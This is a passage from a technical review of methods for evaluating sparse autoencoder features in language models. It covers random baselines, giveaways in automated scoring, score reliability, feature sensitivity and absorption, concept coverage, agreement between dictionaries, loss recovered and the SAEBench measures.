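GPT-4o mini described 200 random live features from each dictionary, then judged 100 texts per feature, half of which activated the feature. Its average accuracy was 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder and 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder of the same design. Korznikov and colleagues also compared the dictionaries on three other common measures. Two of these were probing, which tests whether a single feature can classify texts, for example by sentiment, and causal editing, which tests whether changing features can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others.

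| Dictionary | Variance explained by the reconstruction | Probing accuracy | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across two models and three layers, fully trained autoencoders were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. According to the paper's summary, the baselines match the trained autoencoders, with scores of 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, against 0.72 on both for the trained ones. But those two baseline scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline comes close on every measure.

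The soft-frozen decoder, which does best, is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point $\mathbf{r}$ can be written as

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction at right angles to $\mathbf{r}$. Training is free to choose $\mathbf{u}$, so the feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with almost any concept. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of coinciding with a given concept, and that is true, but it can still point a good part of the way there.

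An interpretability score depends on which texts activate a feature, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, so the frozen encoder is the fairest control for this score. Scores fall with this control, and only about 30% of the features are above 0.7. These features probably score that high because the language model has already arranged its activations so that related texts lie close together, and a random direction with a high threshold will sometimes pick out one such group.

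So random activation patterns lower the score, but random or nearly random directions barely lower it. Someone who steers with the feature needs to know whether $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction the model uses for the concept, and a high score is therefore only weak evidence that it is.

The same paper includes the opposite kind of control, where the right answer is known and a good method should find it. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%, a difference that a reconstruction score doesn't measure. The researchers describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

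### When the test items give away the answer

A scorer might be able to pass the test without using the description, even when the feature is a real one from a trained model. Chen (2026) looked for simple rules that do this in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. The rules may use how a test item was constructed, such as which tokens are marked, but not the description or the text.

Fuzzing, where the scorer judges marked tokens, turned out to be especially easy. In texts that activate the feature, the software behind Neuronpedia marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that text. In texts that don't activate it, the software marks tokens by a seeded random choice. The number it marks is the average number of active tokens in the activating texts, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, which the software leaves unmarked in the activating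 texts.

Here is an example with three activating texts:

| Text | Activations above zero | Active tokens | Marked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 2, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 8, 4, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 6, 1 | 2 | 1 |

The average number of active tokens is 8/3, which rounds up to 3, so every text that doesn't activate the feature gets three marks. Answering "no" for texts with three marks and "yes" for all others is correct every time.

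Chen applied this rule to 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The runs typically contain 20 activating texts and 5 others, so Chen used *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on each kind. The counting rule reached 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that originally scored the runs. For one feature, all 20 activating texts had one mark and all 5 others had two, so the rule made no mistakes.

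Chen had to rebuild the marks because the stored runs don't include them, but running a version of the original software produced the same marks for every item. The rule also requires knowing in advance how many marks the inactive texts get. A version that gets this number from the marks in the run, and answers "yes" for any text with fewer marks than the largest count, scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On a small set of runs for Gemma 2, it was not clearly better than the language models.

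Other test sets have different giveaways. For most GPT-2 features, Neuronpedia stores short excerpts centred on the strongest activation, so 91% of activating excerpts peak on the ninth of 17 tokens. OpenAI's published test sets for neurons list the five strongest texts first.

| Test items | Rule | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 | Count the marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
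| Fuzzing, Gemma 2 (27 runs) | Count the marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Simulation on centred excerpts, GPT-2 | Predict 1 on the middle token, 0 elsewhere | 0.72 | 0.48 (Jev) |
| Simulation, OpenAI's neurons | Predict 1 throughout the first five texts | 0.227 | 0.160 (GPT-4) |

Jev is a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. GPT-4 was never given the order of OpenAI's texts, so it couldn't have used the last rule.

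### Do language models use the giveaways?

A rule that beats the scorer doesn't prove that the scorer uses a similar shortcut, so Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items to give the marks the same distribution in both kinds of text. The counting rule's score dropped to 0.499, which is chance. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two original scorers, changed by only 0.001, so it had apparently been judging the marked words. The other scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is no longer available for the same test. In the stored runs, it accepted activating texts 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. It may have used position, or those texts may be harder to judge.

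Chen then tested simulation on natural text, using 49 features and 64-token excerpts cut at random, so the peak could be anywhere. Chen scored each feature with its own description and again with one shuffled in from another feature. Jev's average correlation was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with the shuffled ones, and the real description scored higher for 46 of the 49 features. An open model with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.194 and 0.019. This is the cleanest evidence in the study that automated scores can measure something about the description. Always predicting the middle token, which had done well on the centred excerpts, scored only 0.003 here.

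A simulation score can also be high because the scorer recognizes which texts activate a feature without knowing which tokens do. Chen therefore splits the correlation into two parts:

$$r = \sqrt{(1-s)(1-\hat s)}\;r_{\text{within}} + \sqrt{s\,\hat s}\;r_{\text{between}}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's average, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the texts' averages. The share $s$ is the fraction of the variance in the true activations that comes from differences between texts, and $\hat s$ is the same fraction for the predictions. In the earlier example, where the scorer predicts 10 on every token of a legal document and 0 elsewhere, $r_{\text{within}} = 0$, $r_{\text{between}} = 1$, $s = 1/3$ and $\hat s = 1$. Its whole score of √(1/3), or 0.58, comes from the second part. Of Jev's 0.331 on natural text, 0.285 came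 from the first part, so most of its score came from finding the right tokens within each text.

These results don't show that published rankings of features or dictionaries are wrong, because a giveaway that raises every score by the same amount leaves the order unchanged. Jev's scores on the centred excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on natural text, and a test that Chen had specified in advance found no harm to the ranking. But that test isn't sensitive, because when Chen planted a position cue in half of the features, it missed the cue in all 200 attempts. A score of 0.84 on these items therefore means little by itself, but a difference between two dictionaries might still be real.

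### How much the settings matter

van der Ben and colleagues asked a different question, which is whether a feature gets the same score when someone repeats the evaluation with slightly different settings. They used two open models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed the collection of text, the example texts drawn from it, the describer, or the wording of the description. They measured consistency by the *intraclass correlation*:

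$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between features rather than between repeated scores of the same feature. If features differ with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one feature's score varies between repeats with a standard deviation of 0.17, the ICC is about 0.26. Values below 0.5 usually count as poor. Slightly negative estimates mean that the repeated scores showed no detectable consistency.

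| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Example texts drawn | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Describer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

(The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.)

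A low value in the first row isn't necessarily an error, because a feature for source code may be clearer on code than on Wikipedia. But scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text. A low value in the second row is harder to excuse, because it shouldn't matter which examples happened to be drawn. Comparing the wording of two descriptions doesn't reveal the problem, because they can mean nearly the same thing while their scores differ widely.

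Fuzzing did badly even when only the wording changed. This is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.69 that Paulo and colleagues found between fuzzing and human ratings. A measure's correlation with anything else can't normally exceed the square root of its reliability, which is 0.5 for an ICC of 0.25. So either their fuzzing scores were much less noisy, or their features differed more in quality. Either way, we can't call fuzzing reliable or unreliable without saying how it was run.

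The study's main conclusion is that these settings account for more of the variation in scores than the design of the autoencoder does. For simulation on Pythia, the draw of example texts accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. Averaging over 250 features reduces the random variation between draws by a factor of about 16. But a different collection of text can shift all the scores together, and averaging doesn't remove that shift. The average simulation score on Pythia ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four collections, so two papers that used different texts could easily report a gap of that size between equally good dictionaries. A single study can still compare designs fairly if it keeps everything else fixed.

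van der Ben and colleagues used only one scorer and one layer per model, so the exact percentages may not carry over. Their method also can't detect the giveaways that Chen found, because a flaw that is present in every setting adds no variation.

### Trying to prove a description wrong

A description is meant to hold for all texts, including untested ones, so the natural way to check it is to look for counterexamples. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* did this and found both false alarms and misses in OpenAI's best-scoring descriptions.

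Many automated tests are poor at finding counterexamples because they use random texts as the examples where the feature is inactive. Suppose a feature is active only on cellos, but its description is "musical instruments". If the test uses 50 texts about cellos and 50 random ones, one of which mentions a piano, the description is right for 99% of them. If the 50 inactive texts are about pianos, trumpets and drums instead, it is right for 50%. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent writes near misses like these for each description, and Bricken and colleagues included a feature's top tokens in other contexts for the same reason.

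*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* turns this idea on the measures themselves. It proposes two sanity checks, one that deletes many of the labels saying where a concept is present, and one that adds false labels. A good measure should drop sharply in both cases, but many common ones hardly change. A small calculation shows why. Suppose that a feature is active on 10 of 1,000 texts, and the concept is present in exactly those 10. Then someone deletes five of the labels, or adds ten false ones:

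| Measure | Correct labels | Half missing | Ten false labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 99.5% | 99% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Specificity | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 100% | 75% | 99.5% |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Accuracy is uninformative here because the feature is inactive on almost every text. There are two kinds of error, missing labels and false labels, and researchers need both sensitivity and specificity because each detects only one. Balanced accuracy falls when labels are missing but barely changes when false labels are added, even though half of the labelled texts are then wrong. Detection tests with equal numbers of active and random texts have the same weakness, and tend to give overly broad descriptions scores that are too high.

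### The least a score should come with

Each of the three critical studies from 2026 ends with recommendations. Chen wants every score to appear next to the best score that a rule can get without the description. Korznikov and colleagues suggest training all three of their baselines on the same data as any new design, and reading the gaps measure by measure. van der Ben and colleagues ask for the text collection, the sampling method, the number of draws, the describer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. Together with the shuffled descriptions and near misses, this gives a short list:

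| Control | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Give each feature another feature's description | The score stays well above chance |
| Apply rules that use only marks, positions and the order of texts | A rule does as well as the scorer |
| Score a random model or a partly random dictionary, with single-token features listed separately | The gap is small |
| Use inactive texts that resemble the active ones | The score drops sharply |
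| Repeat with new example texts | The ICC is below 0.5, or the top features overlap less than twice as much as chance would predict |

Most of these controls are cheap because they only require a sample of features. At the GPT-4.1 price from Andrylie and colleagues, scoring 250 features costs about $21, so five rounds would cost roughly $100.

Unlike the other controls, random dictionaries require training. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of theirs in about 12 hours on one graphics processor. A control matching the largest Claude dictionary would have 455 times as many features and be trained on a much larger model. A smaller control is enough for a score averaged over random features, but not for a score that depends on searching the dictionary for the best match to a concept, because the best accidental match improves as the number of features grows. The largest control dictionaries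 in these studies had only a few hundred thousand features.

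## Missed activations, missing features and unexplained behaviour

A dictionary could pass all these controls and still describe the model poorly. Its features might be inactive on many texts that fit their descriptions. Some concepts that the model represents might have no feature, and the features together might account for only part of the model's behaviour. Someone who scores features one at a time, on texts that activate them, won't notice any of these problems.

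### Texts that should activate a feature but don't

Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure in 2024 because they lacked an unbiased way to produce text about a concept, and because they suspected that many features represent something narrower than their examples suggest, which would make the descriptions too broad.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* avoids faulty descriptions by not using any. For each feature, the researchers took three steps:

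1. They collected 15 snippets that activate the feature, including the ten strongest in a sample of 2 million tokens.
2. They showed the snippets to GPT-4.1 mini and asked for ten new texts of the same kind.
3. They ran the new texts through the model and counted how many activated the feature.

A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activated it. In early trials, the researchers also put an automated description in the prompt, and fewer of the new texts activated the feature. They think the descriptions were too general.

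The method works only if the new texts resemble the real examples without copying them. The human annotators found new texts that failed to activate the feature almost as hard to tell from real examples as those that did activate it. Copying was rare, with a new text and a real example sharing a run of five or more tokens in 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for two real examples.

In a dictionary of one million features for Gemma 2 2B, sensitivity correlated at only 0.24 with the automated interpretability score. Of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Some of the 82 may have had low sensitivity by chance, since a feature that responds to 70% of suitable texts will respond to five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time. Chance can't explain many of the 23, because the same feature would respond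 to two or fewer only about once in 600 times.

Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 in dictionaries of one million, so the larger dictionaries missed about twice as many texts. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often features are active. They also found that sensitivity fell as size increased among smaller dictionaries of seven designs, including one meant to prevent the problems that come with size.

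All these averages are probably too high for the dictionaries as a whole, because the study tested only common features that stay active on short snippets, which excluded 51% of features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger. The researchers also counted any activation above zero as a success, so an alarm that ignores weak activations would miss more.

### Absorption and splitting

One known cause of low sensitivity is *absorption*, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. When a dictionary has a general feature and a more specific one, leaving the general feature inactive wherever the specific one is active reduces the penalty on activity.

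For example, suppose that a model represents "starts with L" as the direction (1, 0) and "lion" as (0, 1). Its activations are then (1, 1) on the word "lion" and (1, 0) on other words that start with L. A dictionary with these two directions needs both features on "lion", each with an activation of 1. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2. If the lion feature has the direction (0.71, 0.71) instead, it can reconstruct (1, 1) by itself, with an activation of 1.41 and a penalty of 0.14. An encoder with weights (1, −1) for the L feature and (0, 1.41) for the lion feature produces these activations. Both dictionaries reconstruct the model's activations perfectly, so training favours the second because its penalty is lower. In that dictionary, the L feature responds to every L word except "lion".

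A reader who looks at texts where the L feature is active will see nothing wrong, because they all contain a word that starts with L. A larger dictionary has room for more specific features, and each one can stop the general feature from activating in more of the cases where it should. This would explain why sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow, and why the sensitivity study found higher values in dictionaries that allow more active features per token, where there is less pressure to leave the general feature out. But the study didn't test how much of the decline is due to absorption.

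*Feature splitting* is a related change, in which several narrower features replace a general one. The smallest Claude dictionary has a San Francisco feature that becomes two features in the medium dictionary and eleven in the largest. One dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained has over a hundred features that mainly respond to the word "the", each in different contexts. Some features merge as the dictionary grows while others split, so they don't form a neat tree.

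Feature splitting does little harm to someone trying to understand a single text, because "'the' in writing about machine learning" is still a good description. It matters more to someone monitoring a concept, because they have to find all eleven San Francisco features. Splitting also means that a dictionary with eight times as many features doesn't cover eight times as many concepts.

### Which concepts get a feature

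Larger dictionaries cover some concepts that smaller ones miss. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features in the medium and large Claude dictionaries that had no counterpart in the smallest. To measure coverage, they gave the model short prompts such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features on the last token. Claude described the features, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. For Feynman, "mid-20th century physicists" would not count, but "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" barely would.

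Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet in the largest dictionary, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Whether a concept had a feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. Common chemical elements nearly always had one, and rare elements usually didn't. The researchers measured this for elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and found a similar threshold in all four. A concept had an even chance of its own feature when its frequency was slightly below

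$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live features}}$$

The largest dictionary has about 12 million live features, so its threshold is a little rarer than one mention in 12 million tokens. The smallest dictionary's threshold is about one in a million. A concept that appears once in 5 million tokens would therefore probably be in the largest dictionary but not in the smallest. If the pattern continues, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features.

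The frequencies are rough, because the researchers searched for each name as a separate word, and a search for the element lead also finds the verb. They also can't tell whether the text that trained Claude or the text that trained the autoencoder matters, since the two were very similar. A commenter on *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* had trained an autoencoder only on chess data and found that all its features were about chess, which suggests that the autoencoder's text matters a great deal. Someone who needs features for a rare danger might do better to add texts about it to the autoencoder's training data than to enlarge the dictionary.

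A concept without its own feature can still be present in the reconstruction. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a dictionary could represent New York City with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State. The missing boroughs may be represented in the same way, but searching the descriptions of individual features wouldn't find them. The researchers thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and estimated that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computation than training the model took.

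### Expected features in GPT-4

Gao and colleagues used four measures to judge dictionaries by more than reconstruction error:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Downstream loss | How much worse the model predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction |
| Probe loss | Whether the dictionary contains features that people expect to find |
| Explainability | Whether simple word patterns predict when a feature is active |
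| Ablation sparsity | Whether removing a feature changes the scores of few tokens or many |

For probe loss, they assembled 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a review is positive, whether a text is base64 and whether a person is an athlete. For each task, they looked for the single feature that gives the best predictions:

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; -\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \ln \sigma(w z_i + b) + (1-y)\ln(1-\sigma(w z_i + b))\,\big]$$

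Here $y$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$ before the autoencoder sets small values to zero, $w$ and $b$ are two fitted numbers, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Always answering "50%" gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, while always giving the right answer a probability of 80% gives a loss of 0.22.

Using the built-in dimensions of GPT-4's residual stream in place of features gave a loss of 0.60. The dictionaries had lower losses, which kept falling during training, although the autoencoders' training did not use the tasks. In the dictionary of 16 million features, the expected features began to develop after about 10 billion of the 40 billion training tokens.

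That comparison favours the dictionary, because the best of 16 million candidates will beat the best of a few thousand partly by luck. Partly random dictionaries also did fairly well on a similar test in control experiments by Korznikov and colleagues. The tasks reflect what people think a model ought to represent, a limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledge. A dictionary could score well on all 61 tasks and still miss most of the rare concepts in GPT-4.

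To explain a feature, a program cut each activating text down to the shortest ending that still activated the feature at half strength or more, then replaced any token that made no difference with a wildcard. The results are patterns like "don't stop" or "can't stop", and checking them against new text takes almost no compute. One feature was active on 97% of the matches for its patterns, but the patterns caught only 56% of its activations. The method can't describe anything more abstract than a word pattern.

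The fourth measure treats the changes in token scores after a feature is removed as one long list, $\mathbf{e}$, with $n$ entries:

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\sum_j |e_j|}{\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}\right)^2$$

The result is 25% if only one of four scores changes and 100% if all four change equally. Removing a feature of GPT-2 small gave 10 to 14%, compared with 60% for a built-in dimension and about 64% for random changes. The features are more selective, but GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so 10% is equivalent to changing the scores of about 5,000 tokens.

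All four measures generally improved as the dictionaries grew, whereas sensitivity got worse in the 2025 study. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a feature for a given concept, but that feature is less likely to activate every time the concept appears.

### Board games, where the answers are known

Nobody has a full list of the concepts that a model represents when it processes ordinary text. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses two small language models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves. The models were never shown a board, but a simple classifier trained on their activations can identify where the pieces are. Possible facts about the board are easy to list. In chess, each of 12 kinds of piece can be on any of 64 squares, which gives 768 facts such as "there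 is a white knight on f3". Othello has 128.

The *coverage* of a dictionary is the average, over all facts, of the score of the best single feature:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\; \max_{i,\,t}\; F_1(i, t, g) \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PS}{P+S}$$

Here $G$ is the set of facts, and feature $i$ counts as active when it exceeds a share $t$ of its maximum. $P$ is the feature's specificity for the fact, and $S$ is its sensitivity. *Board reconstruction* tests features in combination. The researchers used 1,000 games to find features with a specificity of at least 95% for some fact. On another 1,000 games, they treated a fact as true if any of its features was active, and scored the resulting board in the same way.

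| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Classifiers trained on each fact | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The classifiers show that almost all the information is in the activations. The best dictionaries contain most of it too, but they spread each fact over several features. A feature that responds to a knight on f3 only in certain positions might have a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 30%, for an $F_1$ of 0.46. Several such features can together cover most positions, but a search for a single knight-on-f3 feature would find none that is good on its own.

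These scores also pass a control that the automated description scores fail, because they drop sharply when the model has random weights. They showed that dictionaries with 8,192 features had better coverage than those with 4,096, although the two sizes were about equal on an older measure, how well a dictionary restores the model's predictions.

Even with games, the researcher has to guess how the model represents the board. These models represent pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as white or black. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by using only positions where White was about to move. If they had mixed both players' turns, good features would have looked wrong half the time.

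### Do two dictionaries agree?

If autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, two dictionaries for the same model should have similar features. In *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, AIZI checked this with Anthropic's published lists of safety-relevant features. He found that 7 of the 22 features listed for the smallest Claude dictionary had related features in the list for the largest. Biological weapons appeared in both lists, for example, but spying and political revolution appeared only in the smallest dictionary's list. He concluded that the method doesn't find a consistent set of features, and that finding an important one may therefore depend on chance.

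However, the lists include only a selection of features. A commenter was 80% confident that the full dictionary contains matches for at least some of the other 15. The Anthropic paper supports this objection, describing features in the largest dictionary for scam emails and treacherous turns. These look like plausible matches for phishing and betrayal, two features that AIZI counted as missing. His tally is therefore weak evidence about what the dictionaries contain.

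Comparing the directions of all features avoids this problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights, using the same model and the same text in the same order. They matched features between the two dictionaries to maximize average similarity, and called a feature shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by direction both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

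Only 42% of features were shared between dictionaries of 32,768 features for a small model, and 30% between dictionaries of 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B. Across nine dictionaries for the small model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Shared features had better descriptions on average, but some unshared features were also clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.87. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to small groups of characters inside words.

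Agreement between dictionaries fell as they grew, which suggests it would be lower still for dictionaries with tens of millions of features. But agreement was higher for the older design that penalizes activity, which the Claude dictionaries use, than for the design that keeps a fixed number of activations, which the GPT-4 dictionary uses. These experiments therefore don't show how much two Claude dictionaries of 34 million features would agree. Absorption is probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because it gets worse with longer training, while agreement improves.

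Bricken and colleagues were more optimistic in 2023. They compared two separately trained one-layer models and matched each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, which they took as a sign that features exist beyond individual models. But they counted the closest match however weak it was, so the median doesn't separate features that reappeared from features that didn't.

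*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, used 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features for GPT-2. On average, a feature from one dictionary reappeared in about 75% of the others, but many features reappeared in nearly every dictionary and a smaller group in almost none. Only the directions had to match, which is an easier test than Paulo and Belrose's.

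The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. They also tended to respond to the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions and 11% of those for stable features. To see which kind matters more, Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstruction and ran the model on what was left. Removing unstable features worsened the model's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even though they removed four unstable features for every stable one to make up for the lower activity.

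The unstable features differ between dictionaries, but together they occupy much the same region of the activation space. Suppose, for example, that part of the model's activity lies in a plane. One dictionary covers the plane with three features at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another uses three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can rebuild any point in the plane. But the closest features from the two sets are 60° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so by the usual cutoff the dictionaries share no features.

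A feature with no match in another dictionary therefore suggests that it is one of several equally good ways to divide up the same activity. It doesn't prove that the other dictionary missed something. A researcher who builds an argument on such a feature should check that the argument still holds with a second dictionary. This check matters most for rare concepts because rarely active features are less stable. A random sample is also unlikely to include these concepts.

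### Loss recovered

To estimate how much of the model's behaviour the features explain together, researchers usually report the *loss recovered*. They run the model normally, then with the reconstruction in place of the real activations, and then with those activations set to zero. Karvonen and colleagues write it as

$$\frac{H_* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal loss, $H_*$ is its loss with the reconstruction, and $H_0$ is its loss with zeros. If these are 3.0, 3.21 and 4.0, the reconstruction recovers (3.21 − 4.0)/(3.0 − 4.0), or 79%.

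Bricken and colleagues reported 79% for their dictionary of 4,096 features, and 94.5% for one with 131,072 features and a weaker penalty on activity. They warned against taking the first figure at face value. It doesn't mean that 79% of the layer is understood, because the reconstruction uses every feature, including those that nobody can interpret. They also expected the remaining 21% to be much harder to explain, because it probably depends on many rare features that each contribute very little.

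The percentage also depends on how much the loss rises when the activations are set to zero. Bricken and colleagues set a single layer of neurons to zero, and the rest of the model kept working. Setting the residual stream to zero erases everything the model has computed so far. If that raised the loss to 13 instead of 4, a reconstruction with the same extra loss of 0.21 would recover 98%.

Gao and colleagues encountered this problem with their GPT-4 dictionary, which recovered 98.2% of the loss by this method. But when GPT-4 ran on the reconstruction, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. They consider the compute comparison more natural. The 10% figure doesn't mean that the dictionary contains only a tenth of GPT-4's knowledge, because each further reduction in loss takes far more computation than the last.

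### Do the features match the computation?

Even if the features recovered the loss completely, they might not correspond to the steps by which the model reaches its answers. In the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, Templeton and colleagues state that they "lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations". They didn't know how to balance accurate reconstruction against low feature activity, or how to recognize the right balance. Their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features missed up to 35% of it. They also suspected that the model spreads many features over several layers. If so, a dictionary for the middle layer can't fully capture features that later layers help to represent.

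A stricter test runs the model on activations predicted from people's descriptions of the features, instead of on the full reconstruction. Gao and colleagues made an early attempt at this on GPT-2 small by replacing feature activations with values predicted from the features' word patterns. The result explained more of the model than pairs of neighbouring words do. Descriptions do worse in this test if they are vague or miss half of a feature's activations.

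Work from 2025 and 2026 has taken this further for parts of models. The Goodfire study of neurons got its 73% result from the same kind of test, using plain-language descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues identified the features that the predictions depend on and showed that most of them reappear in other dictionaries. Arora and colleagues traced individual outputs back to the neurons that caused them. The sensitivity study made it possible to check thousands of features for missed activations without describing each one.

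Tests that rely on average loss are poor at detecting failures on rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous on one token in 100,000, and the features fail so badly there that the loss on that token rises by 5. The average loss then rises by only 0.00005. In the example with losses of 3.0 and 4.0, this would lower the loss recovered by 0.005 percentage points, which is too little to notice in a published figure.

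## Judging features by the work they make possible

An evaluator can also test whether features are useful, regardless of whether they make sense. The evaluator chooses a task with a checkable result, such as spotting harmful requests or tracing a model's odd behaviour to its cause, and does it both with features and with the simplest other tool that might work. If a feature picks out 90% of harmful requests and a list of keywords picks out 92%, this task doesn't justify training a dictionary of features, though the feature may still be real.

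### Features made from labels

An early comparison of this kind used a very small task. GPT-2 small usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", which requires it to represent the two names and their order. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used labelled prompts to compute directions for these attributes, then compared this *supervised* dictionary with sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders found features that made sense for the task, but editing the supervised features gave better control over the model's answer.

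The comparison also showed that the autoencoders could fail to give a clear feature to an attribute that mattered for the answer, because another attribute had a slightly larger effect on the activations. They also split some yes-or-no attributes into many features that were harder to interpret. Researchers can only run this test when they already know which concepts the model needs, so it can't be extended to most of a large dictionary.

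### Eight measures for 200 dictionaries

Adam Karvonen, who led the study of chess and Othello models, later helped to build a broader test. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combine eight measures, some of which are practical tasks and some of which are diagnostic:

| Measure | What the researchers do | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Run the model on the reconstruction | It predicts text almost as well as before |
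| Automated interpretability | Have a language model describe a feature, then pick out texts that activate it | Most picks are right |
| Sparse probing | Find the feature that best matches a known concept, such as sentiment | That feature alone classifies texts well |
| Absorption | Look for words that a first-letter feature misses and other features cover | Few such words |
| Unlearning | Force features for biology to negative values | The model fails questions on hazardous biology but still answers others |
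| RAVEL | Copy some feature activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" | The model places Paris in Japan but still thinks people there speak French |
| Spurious correlation removal | Set the features for an unwanted cue to zero | A biased classifier gets better at its real task |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Set the features for one class to zero | Only the classifier for that class gets worse |

RAVEL scores are easy to misread because an edit that does nothing scores 0.5. The score is the average of two numbers, one measuring whether the edit changes the intended fact and the other whether it leaves other facts alone. An edit that does nothing gets 0 on the first and 1 on the second. An edit that turned Paris into Tokyo in every respect would get about 1 and 0, which also averages about 0.5. A score of 0.6 is therefore only slightly better than no edit.

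The removal test starts with a classifier that relies on the wrong information. Suppose researchers train it to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. On biographies with an even mix, it might be only 65% accurate because it relies partly on gender. The researchers then zero the 20 features most closely tied to gender. If accuracy rises to 80%, those features held much of the information about gender and little about the job. Karvonen and colleagues chose zeroing over steering because forcing one or two features to extreme values can change the output even when the concept is spread over many others.

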